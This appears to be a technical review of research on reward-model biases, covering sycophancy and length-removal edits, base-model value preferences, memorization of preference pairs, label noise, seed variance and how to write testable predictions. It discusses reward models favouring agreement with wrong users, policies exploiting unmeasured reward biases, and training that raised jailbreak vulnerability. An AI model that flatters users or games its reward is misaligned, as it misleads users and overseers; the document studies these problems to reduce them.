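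### Why removing sycophancy removes useful agreement

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues added the sentence "I think the answer is …" to each question, with a wrong answer filled in, and kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. The rate at which models preferred the user's wrong answer ranged from 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63.3% (DeBERTa).

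The researchers then built a probe from answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and projected it out. The table below averages their results over the four datasets, weighting each equally. Its last two columns cover questions the reward model got wrong on its own, where a user's correct suggestion could help.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | After projection | Followed a right suggestion | After projection |
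|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

In every model, useful agreement fell more than harmful agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, useful agreement fell by 54 points and harmful agreement by two.

An example shows why the two fall together. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to any answer that agrees with the user. On one question, it would otherwise score the correct answer 2 points higher, but the user suggests a wrong one, so the bonus makes the wrong answer win. On another question, it would otherwise score a wrong answer 2 points higher, but the user suggests the correct one, so the bonus makes the correct answer win. Cutting the bonus to 1 point reverses both results.

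So even if one direction represented agreement and nothing else, changing its weight couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing useful agreement. The bonus for agreement would have to depend on whether the user is right, and on the second question the reward model gets this wrong. Fein and colleagues class sycophancy as a high-complexity bias. Their result shows that agreement can be useful as well as harmful, but it doesn't show that the network represents agreement in a complicated way.

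### Checking whether each bias is one direction

As a separate check, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. If a single direction carries the attribute, the AUC should be near 1 for the first classifier and about 0.5 for the second. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models.

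| Attribute | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases, and that style and sycophancy resist linear correction. The numbers support this for hedging and mostly for length, but they don't clearly separate position from style, since both start in much the same range and end near 0.5. The sycophancy row isn't comparable to the others, because the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. This requires detecting from the hidden state whether the suggestion is right, and a low AUC is consistent with the arithmetic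 above.

Style bias is also the smallest of the five and the hardest to interpret. The researchers measured how closely each response matched the style of each of ten language models by comparing the probability that model assigned to the response with the probabilities the other nine assigned. They then correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, and the largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because their training data contained similar text or because such text is better. The correlations also pooled responses to 2,400 prompts, so the arbitrary offset of each prompt's scores could have affected the result.

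### How strong is the evidence of no harm?

Fein and colleagues report that the projections don't significantly degrade the reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before the edits and after removing hedging. It fell to 69.3% after removing length or position, and also after a combined edit that removed length, position, hedging and the preference for particular confidence labels. (The results for individual models imply slightly larger losses, up to 1.0 point.) All the losses were significantly smaller than the researchers' tolerance of 5 points.

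Five points is a generous tolerance. The researchers chose it because it is the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit that dropped the best model to fifth place could still count as harmless. The average also includes the DeBERTa model, which scores 26.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and so has little accuracy to lose. If an edit changes the verdict on 5% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.05/1865), or about half a point, so a tolerance of one or two points would have been workable. The damage to accuracy was still probably small, since the largest loss in any of the newer models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B with length removed.

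Removing a bias direction can also shrink the score gap between preferred and rejected responses, a much larger change that accuracy doesn't measure. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap from 20.2 points to 5.2. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing length, position and hedging together cut it from 10.7 to 5.5. Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gaps as a sign that spurious influences are gone. But only the ratio of score to β matters in KL-regularized training, so a policy trained against the edited model at the old β would stay closer to its reference. It might then look less biased because training had changed it less. A fair comparison would adjust β so that both policies reach the same KL divergence from the reference.

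Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose among 64 answers to each of 807 maths questions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after the length projection. The whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. In those four, length and score were almost uncorrelated within a question before the projection, so there was little length bias to remove.

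On open-ended prompts, the researchers fitted a new probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. The average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge that corrects for length preferred the edited model's choices for four of the five reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%, significantly worse than no edit.

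The team also tried an older correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a single length adjustment across all prompts. When they pooled responses to different prompts, it reduced the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which compares responses to the same prompt.

### Removing several directions and choosing edits per dataset

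Researchers can also remove several directions at once. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) started from pairs in which a reward model preferred a response with a planted flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, to a sound one. They computed a difference of means for each of the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst, and edited w to remove all of these directions. Across eight reward models, accuracy on those flaws rose by an average of 21.1 points. They conclude that several directions describe such failures better than isolated surface cues do.

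However, the selected strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, and a strength of 1 already removes the directions completely. At 2.5, the edited model penalizes the unwanted directions one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward them. So the gains don't show that removing the directions is enough to produce them.

In September 2026, a team with the same lead author published a method that chooses its edits separately for each dataset. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, consider seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They train a sparse autoencoder in which one feature, z, has to track each attribute, using both natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites. The edit for an attribute is

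w′ = w − λ [(w·c)/(c·c)] c, where c = Cov(h, z).

The vector c contains the covariance of each entry of the hidden state with the feature. Scaled to length 1, it takes the place of p, and the edit is then the same operation as the projection by Fein and colleagues, with λ for α. If z were simply 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the rest, and a share q of responses had it, then

c = q(1 − q)(μ₊ − μ₋),

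which points in the same direction as the difference of means. What is new is how the method finds z, sets the strength and decides which edits to use.

For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking requires responses and scores but no preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models, none of which were in the study by Fein and colleagues.

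| Test | Original | Best fine-tuning baseline | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, the least balanced test. Its 1,000 pairs come from a public voting site and were all chosen because people preferred the shorter response, which also had no more formatting than the other. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. RM-Bench-Hard is similarly slanted, since the correct response is always in the plainer style. Neither test can distinguish removing a preference for longer or more formatted responses from reversing it.

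There is also evidence that edits can reverse the length bias. A strength of 1 removes the direction completely, but on Arena-StyleConflict the version with several edits gave Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B a length edit of strength 1.5. With a single edit, that model gained 4.0 points when Liu and colleagues fixed the strength at 1, and 16.4 points at the strength the method chose. Most of the improvement therefore came from going beyond complete removal. Adding pairs in which people preferred the longer response would show how much this reduces accuracy.

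Choosing a single edit for each subset gained 6.0 points on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 1.0 for one fixed edit selected in advance. On RM-Bench-Hard, the fixed edit did slightly better, gaining 6.6 points compared with 6.2. The names of the edits also need checking, because the sycophancy edit probably removes something broader than agreement with the user. It raised one model's accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by 11 points, although that test is about correctness and style.

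Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies against RM-Mistral-7B, with and without the edits, using one run per setting. On 100 held-out prompts, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged 74% of the Qwen3-4B policy's responses needlessly verbose after training on the original scores, and 58% after training on the edited ones. For the Llama-3.2-3B policy, the figures were 70% and 55%. Judged quality rose slightly for the Qwen policy and stayed level for the Llama policy. The team tracked sycophancy and verbosity in these runs, but Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another that nobody is measuring.

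No published work compares BiasReducer with the simpler projection on the same reward models. The comparison would take little work, since both methods edit w in the same way, and it would show whether the autoencoder finds better directions than a difference of means does.

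## Tracing behaviour to the base model, the data and the training steps

Editing the reward direction can weaken a bias without showing where it came from. A developer who wants to keep the bias out of the next reward model needs to know whether to change the base model, the preference data or the length of training. They can find out by training several reward models that differ in only one of these.

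Each training run also depends on a random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the new weights and the order of the data. Suppose a team trains eight reward models from two base models and two datasets, with two seeds for each combination. The team then measures how many percentile points higher each reward model ranks words about relationships than words about achievement.

| Base model | Dataset 1, seed 1 | Dataset 1, seed 2 | Dataset 2, seed 1 | Dataset 2, seed 2 |
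|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 18 | 22 |

The models built on A average 7 and those built on B average 19, a difference of 12 points. Changing the dataset makes a difference of 2 points, less than the 4 points from changing the seed. The team can therefore be fairly sure that the base model has an effect, but not that the dataset does. With one seed per combination, it could not have compared these differences with the variation between seeds. Saving each model at regular intervals during training would show the effect of training steps without extra runs. Published studies report some of these comparisons.

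### A difference that predates preference training

In the comparison of ten open reward models by Christian and colleagues, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement (agency), while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships (communion). On a second word list, sorted by moral theme, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on the "best thing" prompts, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these differences reflected value judgements, they should reverse on the "worst thing" prompts, but only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, which looks more like a general preference for those words, whatever the prompt.

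Five developers trained the ten models on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models before any reward model training. They ranked 82 agency and communion nouns, each a single token in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, by the probability each model assigned to them as answers. On the "best" prompts, Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma ranked the communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts. These results held for both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers normally build on, and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

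Malik and colleagues found a related effect on whole answers, not just one-word ones. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked text written by their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This effect was separate from that of the training data. However, the result concerns which model's text a reward model prefers, not which values it prefers.

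### The mixture-weighted log-ratio

The implicit reward between two language models describes what a reward model would have to favour in order to turn the first into the second. To keep junk tokens from dominating it, Christian and colleagues weight the log-ratio by each token's average probability:

MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. The name stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio.

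| Token | p | q | log q − log p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Rare answer | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| Junk | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

The junk token's log-ratio is 20 times the common answer's, but its weighted score is about 45,000 times smaller. The rare answer also has a lower weighted score than the common answer, although both double in probability. The weighted score therefore isn't the reward in the formula for the optimal policy, and is better read as a way to rank the tokens on which two models' answers differ most noticeably.

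To test the measure, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "best thing" questions with one of ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They checked whether eight candidate measures could recover those words by comparing the altered model with the original. Four measures, including MWLR, recovered all ten words when the test prompts had the same chat format as the training prompts. With a different format, MWLR tied for first with a measure that weights by q alone. The researchers chose MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses its ranking. The test was easy because 50 passes over 360 examples change a model far more than most real differences in training would.

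In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with size. In the first comparison, the lowest-scoring token was a marker for bold text, which shows that the measure also picks up formatting. "That" and the fragment "Un" ranked second and third, probably because they begin longer answers.

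### Reward models trained side by side

The base models differ in the same way as the reward models built on them, but only matched training can show that one difference causes the other. Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork. They saved both models every 1,000 steps and used the greatest-thing prompt to rank the full vocabulary at each checkpoint.

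The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and stopped narrowing after the fourth. The ranks of the agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training. Each step used 16 pairs, so one pass over the data took about 4,800 steps, and the narrowing ended before the second pass began.

Until then, the two models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". By the end, "LOVE" was among the Llama-based model's five highest-scoring tokens. The remaining gap is in how whole categories rank, and the highest-scoring tokens can show quite a different pattern.

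The rest of the ranking took longer to settle. At step 4,000, the Llama-based model's ranking had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so about one pair of tokens in eight was still in the opposite order. For Gemma, τ was 0.85, or about one pair in 13. Because τ compares each checkpoint with the last one, it has to reach 1 at the end and can't show whether more training would have changed the ranking further. The rankings changed fastest early on, but each model had trained on 16,000 training pairs by the first checkpoint, so a repeat of the experiment should save checkpoints more often at the start.

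### How much preference data it takes

To vary the amount of data, the researchers trained additional reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, and about 100,000 pairs largely closed it.

Every run in this experiment made two passes over its data, so the runs with more data also trained for more steps, about 13,000 for the largest and 1,600 for the smallest. In the Skywork runs, the gap stopped narrowing early, which suggests that extra steps on the same data wouldn't have closed it here, but those runs used a different dataset. Christian and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so anyone can compare the large and small runs at the same step.

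The figure of 100,000 pairs doesn't generalize to other base models either. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, widened. After 106,000 pairs, the Qwen-based model still differed from both others.

Some publicly released reward models still showed a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based versions after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used regularization that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its preferences. But these models also differed from the matched runs in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to regularization alone.

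### Which pairs a reward model memorizes

Swapping one dataset for another shows whether the data matter, but not which examples do the work. One way to find out is to leave examples out of training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured counterfactual memorization, which they define for each preference pair as

memorization = P(correct order | pair in training) − P(correct order | pair held out).

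Both terms are averages over many reward models. Each model's probability is calculated from its score gap with the Bradley-Terry formula. If models trained on a pair give the right order an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it give 0.40, the pair's memorization is 0.55. A pair with 0.98 and 0.93 has the same memorization as one with 0.10 and 0.05, so the researchers also analyzed the two terms separately.

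The study trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on each of two datasets. Each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. The study held out all of a person's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn that person's taste from the remaining pairs. One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The other, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and a single language model wrote all the answers.

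Verhoeven and colleagues trained their models for three passes to study memorization, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. By the end, accuracy had dropped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Their models therefore probably memorize more than those of a developer who stops at the peak.

The researchers trained a small network to predict which pairs the models memorized from a long list of each pair's features. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. One of the best predictors was the margin, the difference between people's ratings of the two responses. The larger the margin, the better the models fitted the pair in training, but their performance on held-out pairs hardly changed. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorization misallocated, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for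 the easy pairs and memorize only the hard ones.

There are two reasons to doubt that interpretation. First, the training loss on PRISM included the margin, which could create a link between margin and training fit. The loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, so the same finding there is stronger evidence. Second, a large margin shows only that the choice was easy for the person who made it. If held-out models do no better on these pairs, the pairs weren't easy for the models. Some may reflect strong personal tastes that nobody else's choices could predict, in which case a model could fit them only by memorizing them.

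The evidence that the models learned quirks of the datasets is more convincing. On PRISM, they favoured the typical output of certain language models. People liked those models' answers too, so this is a reasonable guess on average, but it often failed on held-out pairs where a person preferred the answer from a usually weaker model. On COMMUNITY, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the recruitment from a real difference in preferences.

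By contrast, the models relied on length and compliance most for held-out pairs, where they favoured longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. They handled exceptions, such as a preferred refusal or one-word answer, mainly by memorizing them. A policy writes new responses, so the general preference for length and compliance will affect its training more than the memorized exceptions will. Sycophancy played little part. When only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, models that had not trained on the pair were less likely to get it right.

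A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results. But each pair had only five held-out models, so the value for any single pair is noisy. If the probability varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five has a standard error of 0.09. These results are also associations. Showing that a feature causes memorization would require changing it in the training data and training again.

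### Labels that training doesn't fit

Reward models still put some preference pairs in the wrong order after training on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. The developers had trained one on three general datasets and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how the two models ordered the HH-RLHF pairs, and its last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label, leaving out pairs on which it had no preference.

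| Model trained without HH-RLHF | Model trained with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

Training on HH-RLHF changed what the model rewarded. With other features held equal, the model trained without HH-RLHF scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the model trained with it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model trained with HH-RLHF still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, a disagreement that Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance.

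Much of the "resistance" probably comes from the labels rather than from a fault in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the two responses equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs. Where the reward model stayed wrong and GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the reward model about two times in three. The two models could share a bias, but disagreement between people also makes labels unreliable. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a model that matches 74% of the labels isn't doing badly. The 8% of pairs that went from right to wrong may be partly chance, because many pairs have nearly equal scores and a second training run would reverse some of them.

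Some labels contradict others in the same dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) compared HH-RLHF pairs with similar pairs and found 3,873 whose labels went against a consistent pattern among their neighbours. That is about 2.4% of the dataset, so such contradictions can explain only a small part of the 26%. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the data with DPO and examined 14 checkpoints. At step 100, the loss was almost the same on contradictory pairs as on clean ones. Later, it fell on clean pairs but rose on contradictory pairs to well above log 2, the loss when both responses are scored equally. The model evidently didn't learn to follow the contradictory labels, even though it was trained on them. The experiment used DPO's implicit reward, so the result might differ for a reward model with a scoring head.

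### Tracing a bias to its pairs, and predicting it from them

A developer who has found a bias can look for the training pairs that caused it with influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on chosen test examples would change if one training pair were given more or less weight. The estimate uses gradients and needs no retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested the method on reward models built from Llama 3 8B. The researchers flipped labels in sets of 15,000 training pairs to favour either longer or more sycophantic responses. Influence functions detected the flipped labels better than every alternative they tried. The method needs test examples that expose the bias, so it can trace a suspected bias but can't discover a new one.

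Looking at the data directly is simpler. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traced the biases it found to features that were unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected responses in widely used training data. A reward model can learn a bias from such an imbalance, but whether it does may also depend on the base model. Retraining from the same base model with the feature balanced in the data would test whether the imbalance caused the bias.

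*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) analyses preference data before training to list the behaviours it might teach. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to describe each response by its active features, then runs statistical tests to find the features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. On Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, this helped the researchers find that training made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

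A separate experiment planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the data, and Llama 3.1 8B picked up each one. But the experiment altered both the preference pairs and the examples for an earlier training stage, so it doesn't show what the pairs would have done alone.

With enough data, such tests will also flag differences too small to matter. If a feature appeared in 10.5% of preferred responses and 10.0% of rejected ones across 100,000 pairs, the difference would be nearly four standard errors from zero. The size of a difference is thus a better guide than its statistical significance. Bhalla and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO, and nobody appears to have tested whether lists like theirs predict the biases of a reward model with a scoring head.

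### How much depends on the seed

All these comparisons assume that two reward models trained in the same way would behave alike. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of how similar such models are. The researchers trained reward models from one Llama-based model on the same data, five with different seeds and five more with a single seed. Runs with the same seed still differ slightly because of rounding in parallel hardware. The table gives the standard deviations of the models' RewardBench 2 scores, in percentage points.

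| Domain | Five different seeds | Same seed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The average score is fairly stable because ups and downs in different domains cancel out, but scores in individual domains vary much more. If a developer trains one reward model on each of two datasets, a difference of up to about 10 points on safety could easily be due to the seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't help. The five runs with one seed agreed closely on safety, but averaged 9.3 points above the average over different seeds. The standard deviations are also rough, since with five runs the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

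Individual scores vary as well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for a given response ranged from 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7 points). Some of this variance may only reflect the arbitrary offset of each prompt's scores, so the paper also examined the gap between accepted and rejected responses.

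*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that even reward models that perform alike on ordinary test pairs can give very different rewards once a policy has trained against them. It also found that averaging the scores of several reward models generalized better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the seed for preference training. Chance in pretraining therefore matters too, and comparing one Llama model with one Gemma model can't rule it out. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings, however, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference.

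The closest evidence on biases comes from ordinary language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another, and bias scores varied somewhat more across seeds than MMLU scores did. Averaging over the seeds gave more reliable estimates.

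Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a reward model's bias strengths or token rankings change with the seed. Christian and colleagues fixed their seeds and did not report how results vary between seeds. Their main finding doesn't depend on a single run, because it also appears in ten public reward models and in the base models. The claim that about 100,000 pairs close the gap is less secure, because it rests on small differences between single runs. Training both base models on 53,000 and 106,000 pairs, with three seeds for each combination, would show whether those differences are larger than the variation between seeds. This would take 12 runs of models with two or three billion parameters.

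## Writing a prediction that can fail

A prediction that can fail states five things before anyone scores a response: the reward model, the responses, the quantity to measure, the expected direction and size, and the result that would refute it. For example, the differences between Llama and Gemma language models implied that reward models built on them would also differ, and each checkpoint of the matched training runs could have refuted this. Hardly any result could contradict a claim such as "this model likes lists", because it doesn't say on which prompts the preference should appear or how large it should be.

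### Scores, internals and trained policies

A prediction about a reward model can be about its scores on a fixed set of responses, the computation inside the network, or the behaviour of a policy trained against it. Evidence for one kind of prediction doesn't establish the others.

Counterfactual pairs can show that adding a list raises the score, but not that the network represents lists as a single direction. Testing that claim requires an intervention, because even a component with a large attribution may have no effect when patched. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalized verbose answers to maths questions, yet removing the length direction made no significant difference.

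An intervention can't show what a policy will learn. Suppose a list adds 2.3 points to any response, and lists are otherwise unrelated to the score. By the formula for the optimal policy, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of writing a list by exp(2.3), or about 10. A policy that starts out using lists half the time would use them 91% of the time after training. A similar bonus for triple spaces would have almost no effect, because the reference policy hardly ever writes them.

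Real training runs also stop short of the optimum. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which proposes a way to detect whether a developer used private documents in reinforcement learning, compared the strength of a bias in the reward model with its strength in the trained policy. The bias measured 0.48 in the reward model and 0.08 in the policy on one dataset, and 0.53 and 0.12 on another, so about 17% and 23% of it carried over. These results show that a finding about scores can greatly overstate the effect on a policy, though two ratios from one setup don't establish a general conversion rate.

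Some of the reward's information never reaches the policy. Many current algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the new reward's probabilities matched the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as those of a standard judge. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing from either reward in those groups.

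A comparison can show that a particular bias caused a change in the policy only if it holds everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues gave each pair of training runs the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, so that only the scoring head differed.

### From "likes lists" to a test

Wang and colleagues measured a bias strength of 2.30 for lists on 64 how-to prompts. That is a good basis for a prediction, but the test needs new prompts.

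| Part | Loose claim | Prediction that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | "This model" | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Responses | Not stated | Plain-prose answers to 160 new how-to prompts, one per prompt, and a list version of each from three rewriters |
| Quantity | "Likes" | Bias strength |
| Direction and size | Not stated | At least 1 point, with at least two rewriters |
| Refuting result | None | A 95% confidence interval entirely below 1 point, with at least two rewriters |

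A difference of 1 point corresponds to a 73% preference under the Bradley-Terry model, which is large enough to matter. If the intervals include 1, the test is inconclusive, and the researchers shouldn't count it as support. They should also predict a strength below, say, 0.5 on a broad mixture of prompts, where the published figure was 0.02. Otherwise a general preference for lists would look like one specific to how-to guides.

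The number of prompts depends on how much the score difference varies from pair to pair. In the final test by Wang and colleagues, each rewriter supplied about 250 pairs per attribute, and the published intervals imply standard deviations from 0.8 points for "Hope this helps!" to about 7 for a checklist on reporting misconduct. If the standard deviation for lists is 4, the number of pairs each rewriter needs is roughly

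n = (2.8 × 4 / distance from the threshold)².

The factor 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. If the true strength is 2.3, the distance is 1.3 and 74 pairs are enough. With 160 pairs, the test would have the same chance of success at a true strength of 1.9. A small pilot on spare prompts can replace the guess of 4 with a measurement.

New prompts matter because a search tends to select attributes that scored well by chance on the data it used. If 320 attributes had no effect, about 16 of them would pass a test at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues fixed their list of 17 candidates before using the final test set, and seven of them failed on it.

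### How many pairs a preference needs

To call the preference for lists a bias, the researchers must also show that people, or a judge used in their place, don't share it. For each pair, the person or judge only chooses between two versions, which gives less information than a score difference.

Suppose the judge picks the version without the list 55% of the time, and the researchers want to distinguish this from 50%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no preference, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The number of pairs is

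n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780.

With 780 pairs, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so any share above 53.5% counts as significant. If the true share is 55%, the observed share will exceed 53.5% about 80% of the time.

| True preference | Pairs for a single test | Pairs per attribute when testing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,330 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,490 |
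| 60% | 190 | 370 |
| 70% | 47 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 56 |

The judge's win rate for "Hope this helps!" was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. The ending may well be harmless, but the data don't rule out a small penalty.

These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, and pairs of responses to the same prompt usually aren't. If each prompt supplies four pairs with outcomes correlated at 0.3, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, from 780 to about 1,480. Adding new prompts therefore helps more than adding responses to old ones.

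### Several attributes and several rewriters

A researcher who tests 20 attributes that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. It requires nearly twice as many pairs for each attribute, as the last column of the table shows.

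A prediction also needs a rule for when rewriters agree. To require agreement from two of their three rewriters, Wang and colleagues took the second-smallest of the three p-values and doubled it. If only one rewriter shows a real effect, the second-smallest p-value will usually be the lower of two chance results, and doubling corrects for picking the lower one. They then multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required it to be below 0.01.

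For the long bullet points in TikTok ideas, one rewriter's result far exceeded the other two. The decision depended on the next-best strength, 0.99, which had a p-value of about 0.0026. Doubling that p-value and multiplying by 17 gives 0.088, so the attribute failed.

The rule has a gap because Wang and colleagues applied it separately to the reward model and the judge. One attribute that passed was encouraging people who believe a conspiracy theory to gather evidence.

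| Rewriter | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.08 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.17 | 0.11 |

Each half of the claim holds for two rewriters, but both halves hold only for GPT-5 mini. A stricter prediction would require the same two rewriters to show both a positive strength and a low win rate.

Extra rewriters also add less data than they seem to. The score differences from any two of them had a correlation of about 0.5, so three rewrites of one response carry about as much information as 1.5 independent pairs.

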